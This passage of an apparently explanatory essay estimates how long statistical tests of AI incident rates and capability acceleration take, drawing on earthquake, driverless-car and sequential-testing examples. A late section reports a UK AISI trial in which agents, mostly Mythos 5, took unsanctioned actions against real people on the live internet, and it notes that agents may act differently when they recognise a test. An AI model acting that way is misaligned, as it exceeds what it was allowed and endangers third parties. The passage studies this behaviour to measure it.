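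3. Test on new events. Leave out the incidents that suggested the pattern and start counting from a date after the rule was written. In the example of five incidents in three months, the rate during the cluster was 1.7 a month against a normal 0.5. If the rate really is that high, about five months of new data would give a test 80% power. But the tester picked those months because they were unusually busy, so they probably exaggerate any increase. If the rate has only doubled, the test will need about 18 months.

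## Testing for a jump in AI capability

Every new AI model comes with test scores, so data on capability build up much faster than data on serious incidents. How long a tester has to wait depends on what the forecaster means by a jump:

- In a one-off jump, scores rise suddenly above the old trend and then keep rising at the old speed.
- In a change of slope, the speed itself changes and stays changed.
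- A claim about frequency gives the number of jumps to expect in a given period.

Suppose scores have been rising by 15 points a year. After a one-off jump of 6 points, every later model will be about 6 points above the old trend. If the yearly gain doubles instead, models will be 7.5 points above the old trend after six months and 30 points above it after two years. A tester can measure either change from a handful of models, and needs to count rare events only when testing a claim about how often they happen.

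### How often technologies jump

The research group AI Impacts searched 37 technological trends for sudden progress. It found ten events that each clearly added more to some measure of technology than another century of the previous trend would have (Grace 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*). It also counted 53 events that were smaller or less certain (AI Impacts 2015).

Ten events in 37 trends is 0.27 per trend, with a 95% Poisson interval of 0.13 to 0.50. A yearly rate also depends on how long each trend lasted. If the trends averaged 100 years, there was one large jump per 370 years of trend. A single measure followed for a decade would then have a 2.7% chance of a large jump, and someone who followed 20 independent measures for a decade would have a 42% chance of seeing at least one. These figures are probably too high for a typical technology, because the group was looking for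 historic cases of abrupt progress.

Suppose a forecaster claims that large jumps are ten times as common in AI. As with incidents, detecting a tenfold rate takes about 0.3 expected events under the null model. Here, that means following one measure for 111 years, or 20 measures for five and a half years. But one strong model can raise scores on all 20 measures at once, so the measures would not be independent.

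The base rate also has to come from jumps of a similar size to the one being forecast. Anthropic tracks its models on the AECI, its version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Claude Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the earlier trend for Anthropic's models. That trend rose 13.6 points a year, so the jump equals about five months of earlier progress. AI Impacts' threshold for a large jump is a hundred years of earlier progress, so its base rate doesn't show how often to expect five-month jumps. Forecasters should therefore state the size of a jump in years of earlier progress.

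### How quickly a change of slope shows

Let x be a model's release date and y its score, and suppose the scores scatter around a straight line of slope β with standard deviation σ. The usual estimate of the slope, by least squares, is

b = Σ(x − x̄)y / Σ(x − x̄)²

where x̄ is the average release date. Each score is the line's value plus an error, ε. The line contributes exactly β to the estimate, and the errors contribute Σ(x − x̄)ε / Σ(x − x̄)². If the errors are independent, the top of that fraction has variance σ²Σ(x − x̄)². Dividing by the square of the bottom and taking the square root gives the standard error of the slope:

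σ / √Σ(x − x̄)²

If m models arrive each year at a steady pace for T years, there are mT of them, and their average squared distance from the middle date is about T²/12. The sum is then mT³/12, and the standard error becomes

σ√(12/m) / T^1.5

The error shrinks quickly because a longer record contains more models and spreads them over more time. A record four times as long has an error one eighth as large.

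For Epoch's index, assume 7.4 record-setting models a year, a scatter of 1.5 points and a known old slope of 15 points a year. That scatter is plausible, since the 90% intervals that Epoch AI gives for o1-mini, o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 correspond to standard errors of roughly 0.9 to 1.5 points. The standard error of the slope is then 1.91/T^1.5 points a year. With a one-sided false-alarm rate of 5% and 80% power, the change has to be at least 2.49 standard errors:

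| Increase in slope | Extra points per year | Time needed | Record models in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 | 26 months | 16 |
| 20% | 3 | 16 months | 10 |
| 50% | 7.5 | 9 months | 5 or 6 |
| 100% | 15 | 5.6 months | 3 or 4 |

A doubled slope can therefore be detected in about half a year, whereas a doubled rate of serious incidents takes 91 years to detect at one incident a decade. Halving the change in slope makes the test only 1.6 times as long, while halving a small change in an incident rate makes a count test about four times as long.

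### Why half a year is optimistic

With only four evenly spaced models, the test for a doubled slope has 92% power if the tester already knows that the scatter is 1.5 points. If the tester has to estimate the scatter from the same four models, power falls to about 62%. Adding a fifth model, about seven weeks later, would raise power above 90%.

The old slope is never known exactly either. If the tester estimated it from 19 months of models released at the same pace, its standard error would be 0.96 points a year. This uncertainty barely affects the test for a doubled slope, but it lengthens the test for a 20% increase from 16 months to 23.

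A more serious problem is that successive records are not independent. Companies build new models on old ones, and a lucky score can stop an equally good later model from setting a record. If the correlation between consecutive models' deviations from the line is 0.5, and halves with each further step, the variance of the slope in a long series is about three times as large as it would be with independent deviations. A test then takes about 1.4 times as long.

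Some deviations from the trend may be permanent. Suppose each new record improves on the last by the usual amount plus or minus 1.5 points, and all later models keep the resulting gain or loss. The standard error of the slope is then 4.08/√T, which shrinks much more slowly. Detecting a doubled slope would still take about half a year, but detecting a 20% increase would take more than 11 years. Anyone who promises a test result for a small acceleration in 16 months is therefore assuming that a model's lead over the trend is temporary.

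A one-off jump can also look like a change of slope. If the true slope stays at 15 but a jump of 5.8 points occurs in the middle of a one-year record, a line fitted to that year has a slope of 23.7, or 1.6 times the old one. The ratio falls to 1.4 if the new line has to start where the old one ended. A model that includes both a jump and a new slope avoids this mistake. If the jump is in the middle of the record, this doubles the standard error of the slope and lengthens the half-year test to about nine months.

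### METR's time horizons and the choice of start date

METR measures a model by its time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. Length here means how long a skilled human would take. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, gives a different doubling time for each start date:

| Models released since | Doubling time | Doublings per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 197 days | 1.9 |
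| 2023 | 131 days | 2.8 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 4.1 |

Progress since 2024 looks 2.2 times as fast as over the whole series. But all three estimates include the models released since 2024, so they do not independently confirm an acceleration. The shortest record also gives the noisiest slope. If models had arrived steadily, the error in a slope fitted to two years of data would be about 6.5 times the error in one fitted to seven years. An analyst who tries several start dates and reports the shortest doubling time is therefore likely to pick one that noise has made too short.

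Testers can calculate how much this search inflates false alarms. Suppose a long record has a constant slope, and an analyst tries every possible date for a bend, leaving out a share a at each end of the record. For each date, the analyst divides the apparent increase in slope by its standard error and compares the result with a cutoff, u. As the date moves along the record, this ratio rises above the cutoff on average

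(√3 / 2π) × ln((1 − a)/a) × e^(−u²/2)

times. The logic is the same as in Alm's calculation for sliding windows of incidents. With 15% left out at each end and the usual cutoff of 1.645, the answer is 0.12. Adding the 5% chance that the ratio is already above the cutoff at the first date gives a false-alarm rate of up to 17%. The cutoff has to rise to about 2.25 to bring it back to 5%.

METR's difference is large enough that such a search is unlikely to explain all of it, but its exact size is much less certain. Epoch AI found a 40% acceleration in METR's horizons from October 2024, using data up to December 2025. Epoch compared the slopes before and after a single break, whereas the figure of 2.2 comes from comparing the most recent models with the whole series. A forecast of "twice as fast" therefore needs a stated baseline period.

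In March 2026, METR published a correction that lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut removes about a third of a doubling, or 29 days of progress at the fastest rate, a doubling every 89 days. If the correction grew steadily from zero for early-2024 models to 20% for the latest ones, that doubling time would lengthen to about 93 days. This would barely change the trend, but a 20% cut to one model's horizon could eliminate its apparent one-month lead over the trend.

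The task suite is now a bigger limitation. Only 5 of its 228 tasks would take a skilled person 16 hours or longer, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. If a model solved four of those five tasks, the 95% interval for its success rate on tasks that long would be 28% to over 99%, so the model's time horizon could be close to 16 hours or several times as long.

Such a ceiling can hide an acceleration. If testers record "at least 16 hours" as exactly 16, the strongest models appear to stop improving. Leaving those models out removes what would be the best evidence of a steeper slope. Longer tasks would solve the problem, but testers would have to give them to older models too, because otherwise the change in tasks could itself create a break in the trend.

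### How Epoch found its break

Epoch AI reports that the best score on its index also rose faster after April 2024, by about 15 points a year compared with about 8 before, an acceleration of roughly 90%. Epoch extended the index back to December 2021 to get a longer baseline, but warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

Epoch AI did not specify April 2024 as the break date in advance. Its method assumes exactly one break and picks the best-fitting date, as the Oslo group's method does for wars. Epoch AI fits a straight line to the data on each side of the break. It acknowledges that real accelerations may be more continuous and need other methods.

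The estimated break date is also uncertain. If 15 models on each side of the break scatter by 1.5 points around trend lines with slopes of 8 and 15, the standard error of the date is about two months. Noisier early scores or dependence between models would make it larger.

Epoch says the break roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But OpenAI released the first ones, o1-mini and o1-preview, in September 2024, five months after the estimated break in April. If the April date is right, reasoning models could not have started the acceleration, though they could have sustained it.

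In another calculation, Epoch starts from the September release. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Starting from a known event avoids the search for a break. However, the comparison is between kinds of model as well as rates of progress. Developers may have put less effort into non-reasoning models once they turned to reasoning, which would exaggerate the difference.

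A better safeguard against a chance break is to test it on data not used to fit it. Epoch AI did this for four measures of capability by fitting several kinds of curve and comparing how well each predicted held-back scores. For three of the measures (Epoch's own index, the logarithm of METR's horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks), an accelerating trend predicted better than one straight line from 2023 onward. Two independent straight lines predicted best across these three. The fourth measure did not show strong evidence of a speed-up.

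The agreement among the three measures is good evidence that the result does not depend on a lucky choice of date. It is weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be, because the measures cover many of the same models. All three also depend on how analysts convert test results to a scale, since capability has no natural unit. Stretching the upper part of the scale would make a straight trend bend upwards.

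### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models, includes a threshold concerning AI that speeds up AI research enough to double the pace of progress for a sustained period. A slope test can test whether the pace has doubled and, with enough time, whether the doubling lasts. Showing that AI caused it requires other evidence.

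In the system cards for its new models, Anthropic tests for acceleration by dividing the recent slope of the AECI by the earlier slope. Only models that advance the company's frontier affect the calculation. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a line to eight frontier models up to Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 scored only 1.0 point above that line and lower than Mythos Preview, which had come out earlier, so it did not affect the ratio.

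At that stage, a jump and a change of slope were very hard to tell apart. Mythos Preview appeared about half a year after October 2025, when Anthropic's progress is now thought to have accelerated. If the old slope of 13.6 points a year had doubled that month, models would have been about 6.8 points above the old trend by then, close to the 5.8 points for Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7's ordinary score fitted a one-off jump better, although Mythos models are larger than Opus models and the two families may follow different trends.

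METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had more data. Anthropic gave METR scores for unreleased models, including three that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express. METR estimated that the AECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If someone chose October 2025 because the scores began rising faster then, that interval is probably too narrow.

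The unreleased models affected the result. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the ratio at 1.7, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that anyone who looks only at public models could still see a step at Mythos and no other change. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

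With the newer models included, a jump alone no longer explains the scores. But dprkay (2026) refitted METR's graph without Anthropic's Sonnet models in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos plus a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits quite well. A tester would need about 13 more months of models, at 7.4 models a year, to tell a slope ratio of 1.63 from one of 1.9. The unreleased models may also add less information than the same number of unrelated models would, because two of them share dates with public models, which dprkay takes to mean that they are different versions of the same underlying models.

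Detecting an acceleration is also much easier than showing that the slope has at least doubled. If the old slope is 15 points a year, the threshold for doubling is 30. A true slope of 37.5, or 2.5 times the old one, exceeds that threshold by 7.5 points, and the table gives nine months for detecting a difference of that size. If the true slope is 2.2 times the old one, the test takes 16 months. If it is exactly twice the old one, the estimate will fall below the threshold about half the time, however long the test lasts.

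Uncertainty about the old slope makes the test take even longer, because the threshold is twice that slope and so has twice its standard error. With the earlier standard error of 0.96, the threshold of 30 has a standard error of 1.92. The test for a ratio of 2.5 then takes between ten and eleven months. A test for a ratio of 2.2 could never reach even 50% power, because data from new models cannot improve the estimate of the old slope.

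### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR believes that AI is responsible for most of the acceleration, and Infobae reports METR's estimate as about 80%, with considerable uncertainty. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed and the overall ratio is 1.9, AI alone multiplied the pace by 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 1.72. At the same 80% share, the overall ratio would have to reach 2.25 for AI alone to double the pace. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values above and below 2.25.

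METR's staff have nevertheless judged more directly whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, quoted by thezvi, thinks the report and Anthropic's policy suggest that the company has already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

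The evidence for AI as the cause is mostly indirect. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Staff interviews and surveys are consistent with AI doubling the pace. But METR treats the highest estimates of staff's own speed-up, up to 12-fold, as very weak evidence, because people answered informal polls with little effort and one person's faster work does not speed up a whole company by the same factor. In May, METR (2026) had made similar criticisms of a survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report, citing its small sample and the framing of its questions.

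*nostalgebraist's Shortform* offers a rival explanation, that Anthropic may simply have gotten the same benefit from large-scale reasoning training that OpenAI got a year earlier. The industry's acceleration in 2024 was mainly at OpenAI, whose slope roughly doubled around the time it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's slope did not change then, but it roughly doubled in late 2025. Few people attributed OpenAI's acceleration to AI assistance, because the coding agents of 2024 were much weaker.

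METR doesn't rule out this explanation. It thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since. It also says that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the ratio, and that the AECI focuses on tasks whose answers are easy to check. However, METR may have given too little weight to signs that some growth rates have recently risen further.

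Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also said that Anthropic's public August risk report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, defended the redactions as a way to avoid helping other developers go faster. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised that the company would do its own analysis of where it stands against its policy.

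Future scores could help distinguish the two explanations. A one-time change in training methods would leave the new slope at roughly 29 points a year. If better AI keeps making research faster, the slope may continue to rise. Detecting a further 20% increase would take about ten and a half months at 7.4 independent models a year. A steady slope would be weaker evidence against AI assistance, because research could become harder while AI made researchers more productive.

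## Getting an answer in fewer years

Testing whether serious AI incidents happen once a decade or twice a decade takes about 91 years. Testers can shorten the wait by watching more places, measuring use instead of time, counting milder events or running experiments. Each method adds an assumption that the 91-year test does not need.

### Watching many places at once

According to the seismic gap hypothesis, another large earthquake is least likely just after a fault has had one, and becomes more likely as stress builds up again. A stretch of fault that has been quiet for a long time, called a gap, should therefore have a large earthquake soon. Nobody can test this quickly on a single fault. McGuire (2008), in *Seismic Cycles and Earthquake Predictability on East Pacific Rise Transform Faults*, puts the typical interval between a fault's largest earthquakes at 50 to 500 years, but instrumental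 records go back only about 100 years.

In 1979, McCann and colleagues applied the hypothesis to 125 zones around the Pacific. They coloured the zones with the highest earthquake potential red and those with the lowest green, with orange in between. Over 40 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or above struck in the next ten years, and Kagan and Jackson (1991), in *Seismic Gap Hypothesis*, used them to reject the forecast. Rong, Jackson and Kagan (2003), in *Seismic gaps and earthquakes*, repeated the test with 20 years of data:

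1. They counted the zones of each colour that had at least one earthquake of magnitude 7 or above. About 48% of the orange and green zones did.
2. They turned the hypothesis into a number. If red zones were 1.5 times as likely to have an earthquake, 72% of them should have had one, or about 12 of the 17.
3. They calculated how surprising the real count was. Only four or five red zones had an earthquake, depending on the catalogue. At 72%, a count of five or fewer has a probability of about 1 in 3,000.

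Rong and colleagues chose the factor of 1.5 themselves, because the original forecast only ranked the colours. The result barely depends on this choice. With a factor of 1.1, the probability of five or fewer would still be only 4.5%, and it would be 10% if red zones were no different from the others.

Observing 17 red zones for 20 years gave 340 zone-years of data, which would have taken 340 years to collect from a single zone.

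A later forecast by Nishenko gave probabilities for earthquakes of a specified size in about 100 zones. *New Seismic Gap Hypothesis* (Kagan and Jackson, 1995) found that the forecast predicted such earthquakes in 9.2 zones in its first five years, but they occurred in only two. After ten years the prediction was 17.5 zones and the count was five, while a Poisson model that used past earthquake rates had predicted 3.3. One reason the forecast was too high was that Nishenko had included some zones because they had two or more earthquakes in earlier centuries, which made their rates look too high. A forecaster who estimates the rate of AI incidents only from laboratories that have already had several would make the same mistake.

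According to Rong and colleagues, Nishenko and Sykes (1993) defended the hypothesis in *Comment on "Seismic gap hypothesis"* by replying that the 1979 forecast concerned earthquakes of magnitude 7.5 or above. At that threshold, about a quarter of the orange and green zones had an earthquake, but no more than two of the 17 red zones did. The probability of two or fewer is 2% if red zones were 1.5 times as likely as the others to have one, and 0.1% if they were twice as likely. The higher threshold therefore weakened the evidence against the hypothesis, but the results still counted against it.

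In *Intermediate- and long-term earthquake prediction*, Sykes objected more broadly to combining earthquakes that break the full depth of a fault with smaller ones that break only part of it. He argued that the larger ones recur fairly regularly, while the smaller ones cluster. The boundary between them is around magnitude 7.5 where one plate slides beneath another, but around 5.9 on faults like the San Andreas. A catalogue with a single low magnitude threshold would then mostly describe the smaller earthquakes.

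McGuire gained observations another way, by choosing faults where the largest earthquakes recur quickly. On a group of faults in the East Pacific, he identified 16 pairs of earthquakes that had broken overlapping areas. The intervals within pairs were close to five years, and their standard deviation was about a fifth of their mean. If the timing were random, the standard deviation would equal the mean. This supports a regular cycle, but these faults are unusually simple, so the result may not apply to others. *A Test of the Earthquake Gap Hypothesis in Mexico* (2023) found that a gap forecast did worse than chance. The forecast had given four segments at least a 70% chance of an earthquake within 20 years, and none of the four had one.

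### When laboratories can be pooled

Pooling AI laboratories shortens a test only if the forecast is about individual laboratories. Suppose one forecaster expects one serious incident a decade at each laboratory and the other expects two. Ten laboratories then provide ten laboratory-years of observation every year, and the 91-year test takes about nine years. If the forecasts are instead for one and two incidents a decade across the whole industry, the test still takes 91 years, because counting incidents by laboratory doesn't produce more of them.

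Laboratories can be pooled even if their rates differ, because each forecaster can give a separate rate for each laboratory and the tester can add up the expected counts. But the tester can learn little about any single laboratory from the pooled total. If incidents double at one laboratory and fall by the same number at another, the total stays the same.

Laboratories also share suppliers, test environments and methods. If the correlation between any two of the ten is 0.3, they are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or 2.7, independent laboratories by the formula for related forecasting questions. The test then takes about 34 years instead of nine.

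A tester should therefore compare the laboratories' separate records before pooling them, although large differences can go undetected in a small sample. If five equally busy laboratories had ten incidents between them, the tester could reject equal rates at the 5% level only if one laboratory had at least six.

### Counting miles instead of years

Exposure can accumulate much faster than calendar time. In 2016, the research organisation RAND studied whether test drives could show that driverless cars were as safe as human drivers. Human drivers in the United States were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

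Let p be that rate per mile. If a driverless car has the same rate, the probability of driving n miles without a death is (1 − p)^n, which is very close to e^(−pn). To exclude the human rate at the 5% level, this probability has to fall to 5%:

n = −ln(0.05) / p = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

This is the rule of three with miles in place of years, and it agrees with the 275 million miles that engineering.com reports in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and ten thousand cars would need 46 days. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles.

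The calculation assumes that every mile carries the same risk. Ten thousand cars driven for 46 days in summer would not be tested on icy roads. If the developer updated the software halfway through, only half of the miles would test the new version. The formula also treats deaths as independent, although one crash can kill several people.

In 2024, the American traffic death rate was 1.20 per 100 million miles driven, which lowers the requirement to 250 million miles. As in the test of 30 quiet years, a car with half the human rate would have only a 22% chance of passing.

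Injuries are far more common, at 77 per 100 million miles in RAND's figures for 2013. Suppose a driverless fleet has covered 100 million miles with 40 injuries and no deaths:

| | Injuries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Expected at the human rate | 77 | 1.2 |
| Observed in this example | 40 | 0 |
| Rates compatible with the data, relative to human drivers | 0.37 to 0.71 | 0 to 2.5 |
| Miles needed to detect a halved rate with 80% power | 25 million | 1.6 billion |

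These data would be good evidence that the fleet injured fewer people per mile, but not that it killed fewer, because human drivers would have a 30% chance of covering the same distance without a death.

Even the result for injuries needs a fair baseline. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, criticises comparing driverless cars in low-risk conditions with human averages that include high-risk ones. If human drivers on the streets a fleet uses had 0.6 deaths per 100 million miles, the cars would need about 500 million death-free miles rather than 250 million.

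### Lowering the severity threshold

Counting injuries gives a faster answer than counting deaths because injuries are about 64 times as common. Earthquake researchers can similarly get more events by lowering the magnitude threshold. At a slope of 1, lowering it by one unit gives about ten times as many earthquakes.

Nandan, Ouillon and colleagues (2019), in *Forecasting the rates of future aftershocks of all generations is essential*, compared seven earthquake models for California at thresholds of 4.95, 3.95 and 2.95. They made forecasts for one year and for five years at each threshold, which gave six experiments. The procedure was simple:

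1. Fit each model to earthquakes before the forecast period.
2. Forecast where earthquakes above the chosen threshold will strike.
3. Score the models against each other on the earthquakes that occurred.
4. Move the period forward by a year and repeat.

The evidence in favour of the winning models grew stronger as the magnitude threshold fell, because there were more earthquakes to score. The best model includes future aftershocks and lets their behaviour vary from place to place. It beat all its rivals in every experiment, and even its least convincing win had a P value of about 1 in 80,000. That win came at the highest threshold, magnitude 4.95, so the larger earthquakes alone were enough to identify the best model. The smaller ones mattered more for second place, because a simpler aftershock model was hard to separate from two of its rivals at magnitude 4.95 but clearly ahead of them in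 one-year forecasts at the two lower thresholds.

The exact P values may be inaccurate. They come from the T-test that gave too many false alarms in the Italian simulations, and the five-year periods overlapped, so many earthquakes were counted more than once.

The lower thresholds also revealed errors in the predicted totals. At magnitude 4.95, the totals usually agreed with the observed counts, but Nandan and colleagues warn that there were too few earthquakes to show a disagreement. At 2.95, most forecasts failed. Nandan and colleagues attribute this partly to clustering, which the Poisson test ignores, and partly to a long-term fall in California's background earthquake rate.

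Lowering the threshold assumes that a model's skill at forecasting small events carries over to large ones. A 2014 earthquake swarm in northwest Nevada shows how this assumption can fail. Every model forecast too few earthquakes there, which lowered the scores at the two lower thresholds. Most of the swarm was below magnitude 4.95, so the error didn't affect scores at the highest threshold. Someone interested only in large earthquakes who tested the models at a lower threshold would have marked them down for an irrelevant error.

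The study also could not show which model was better at forecasting severity, because all seven assumed the same mix of magnitudes.

A severity law can fail badly on a single fault. Sykes gives the example of the Loma Prieta section of the San Andreas fault, which broke in the large earthquakes of 1906 and 1989. A Gutenberg–Richter law that fitted those two earthquakes would predict about 80 earthquakes of magnitude 5 or above between 1906 and 1989, but the section had at most five. Forecasting the large earthquakes from the small ones would therefore have underestimated the rate of large earthquakes at least 16-fold.

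Part of that gap may come from Sykes's choice of a section where a large earthquake had just occurred. Rong and colleagues cite work by Kagan showing that earthquakes in the Pacific zones had the same mix of sizes as those in the worldwide catalogue. Sykes's reply to this kind of evidence is that combining data from many faults hides the differences between them. A severity law can therefore hold for a whole region and still be wrong for one fault.

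### When near misses mislead

A near miss is an event that could have caused an accident but did not, such as an AI agent attempting to delete a customer's data before a safeguard stops it. Testers can estimate the number of accidents by counting near misses and dividing by the usual number of near misses per accident. This assumes the ratio stays constant.

Suppose agents attempt 200 seriously harmful actions a year and a safeguard stops 99% of them. That produces 198 near misses and two accidents, a ratio of 99 to 1. The table shows what happens when the number of attempts or the quality of the safeguard changes:

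| | Attempts | Share stopped | Near misses | Accidents | Accidents predicted from the old ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 200 | 99% | 198 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Weaker safeguard | 200 | 98% | 196 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Fewer attempts, much weaker safeguard | 100 | 96% | 96 | 4 | 1.0 |
| More attempts, stronger safeguard | 400 | 99.5% | 398 | 2 | 4.0 |

In the second row, accidents double while near misses fall slightly, because each attempt that gets past the safeguard counts as an accident instead of a near miss. In the third, near misses fall by half while accidents double. A company that measured safety by near misses would report an improvement even though its accident rate had doubled.

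The ratio also changes if staff start to record a larger share of near misses.

Counting near misses gives a faster test than counting accidents. With a known baseline of 198 near misses a year, a test for a doubled rate takes about 17 days, while the same test on two accidents a year takes four and a half years. But the 17-day test only detects a change in near misses. Applying the result to accidents assumes that the ratio between the two has stayed constant, which can only be checked by observing accidents. It is safer to measure attempts and the safeguard separately. The tester can count the attempts in ordinary use, run deliberate attacks to find what share gets past the safeguard, and multiply the two to estimate the number of accidents. This still assumes that the deliberate attacks are as hard to stop as the real attempts.

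### Creating the exposure in a trial

Experiments can produce in days situations that might take years to arise in ordinary use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did so unintentionally while testing how well AI agents could solve cybersecurity challenges. AISI (2026) reports that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people or organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. The runs took place from 25 to 28 July 2026 and covered two challenges, according to the technical report that Willison (2026) quotes. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no real-world harm.

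The observed rate is 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. If the runs are independent and have the same probability of misconduct, the 95% interval is 4.0% to 14.6%. Counting the 19 actions instead would make the interval too narrow, because several came from the same run.

Even the interval for runs describes an average over very different models. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) quotes AISI's breakdown, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol took two. The trial covered seven models, according to *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026). GPT-5.6-Sol's two actions occurred in at most two of the ten runs, so at least eight of the runs were Mythos 5's.

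If each model had about 17 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in roughly half of its runs. The five models that took no unsanctioned action would have had about 87 runs between them, which puts the upper limit on their average rate at 3.4%. A pooled rate of 8.2% would then be far too low for Mythos 5 and too high for most of the others. Testers should pool models only after checking that their separate results are similar.

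The rate also depends heavily on the conditions. Lagonsin describes them as deliberately permissive, with internet access and the filters against cyber misuse turned off. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that neither model is commercially available in the configuration that AISI tested. To estimate a rate for ordinary use, a tester would need at least one more number:

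rate in ordinary use = share of runs with similar conditions × rate under those conditions

The pooled rate would imply 82 runs with unsanctioned actions per million if one ordinary run in 1,000 had similar conditions, and 82 per billion if one in a million did. The trial does not measure how often ordinary runs have those conditions, and the formula leaves out misconduct under other conditions.

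A controlled trial is much better suited to comparing two settings. A tester could randomly assign runs to have the filters on or off and keep everything else the same. Detecting a fall from 8.2% to 4.1% with 80% power would take about 420 runs in each setting, or about four weeks in total at AISI's pace of 122 runs in four days. The result would show whether the filters worked in that trial, but applying it to ordinary use would mean assuming that the filters work equally well on other tasks and that the agents do not behave differently when they recognise a test.

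### Gains and added assumptions

| Method | Gain in the example | Added assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool many places | 340 zone-years in 20 years | The forecast applies equally well to every place, and events are independent | Places differ or share a cause |
| Choose places where events recur quickly | 16 intervals of about five years, instead of 50 to 500 | Fast systems behave like slow ones | Fast systems are unusually simple |
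| Count exposure | 275 million miles in 46 days with 10,000 cars | Every mile or run carries a similar risk | The software changes, or the conditions are unusually easy |
| Lower the severity threshold | About ten times as many earthquakes for each unit of magnitude | Skill at forecasting small events carries over to large ones | Small events have different causes |
| Count near misses | 17 days instead of four and a half years | The number of near misses per accident stays constant | A safeguard or reporting practice changes |
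| Run a controlled trial | Ten runs with unsanctioned actions in four days | Behaviour in the trial carries over to ordinary use | Ordinary use rarely creates the same conditions |

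## What to conclude before the test is finished

Even with these shortcuts, people will often have to act before a test is finished. They will also check the record while they wait, and stopping the test as soon as the result seems clear makes false alarms more likely.

### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

Suppose the null model is 0.5 serious incidents a year and the rival forecast is 1.5. A fixed-length test runs for six years and rejects the null model if there are seven or more incidents, with a false-alarm rate of 3.4%. A tester might instead check every year, using the 5% cutoff for the time elapsed, which is three incidents after one year, four after two, five after three, six after four or five, and seven after six. If the null model is true, the chance that at least one of these six checks rejects it is 6.7%, twice the false-alarm rate of the single check at the end.

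The increase is modest because counts are whole numbers, which makes most of these cutoffs stricter than 5%. Five evenly spaced two-sided checks at the 5% level give a false-alarm rate of 14% when the score follows a normal curve, and twenty give 25%. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) notes that the rate can reach 100% if the tester may collect data forever and stops the first time the P value is low enough.

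Researchers commonly check whether their results are significant before deciding whether to collect more data. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted doing this.

One remedy is to plan a few looks at the data and require stronger evidence at the early ones. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes the O'Brien–Fleming design, which does this while keeping the final cutoff close to the ordinary one. For a one-sided 5% test with one interim look halfway through, the cutoffs are about 2.37 and 1.68 standard deviations, compared with 1.645 for a test with a single look. The tester can stop early if the evidence is overwhelming and loses very little power by the end.

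### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald's sequential test, from the 1940s, lets the tester check the data continuously. The tester keeps a running score, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. For rates of 0.5 and 1.5 a year, each incident adds ln 3, or 1.10, and each year of observation subtracts 1, the difference between the rates. The tester stops and accepts the higher rate if the score reaches 2.77, or the lower rate if it falls to −1.56.

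These boundaries give a false-alarm rate of at most about 5% and a power of about 80%. A score of 2.77 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 16, so any record that stops there is at least 16 times as probable under the higher rate. If such records have a total probability of 80% under the higher rate, they can have at most 80/16, or 5%, under the lower rate. At −1.56, the ratio is 4.75 to 1 in favour of the lower rate. If 95% of records stop there when the lower rate is true, 95/4.75, or 20%, will stop there when the higher rate is true.

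Here is a record that stops at its sixth incident:

| Incident | Years since the start | Score just before | Score just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | −0.70 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.2 | −0.10 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 0.30 | 1.40 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 0.90 | 1.99 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 1.29 | 2.39 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 1.89 | 2.99 |

If no incidents occur, the test stops after 1.6 years, when the score reaches −1.56, and favors the lower rate. That verdict is fairly weak, because someone who started at even odds should still give the higher rate a 17% probability.

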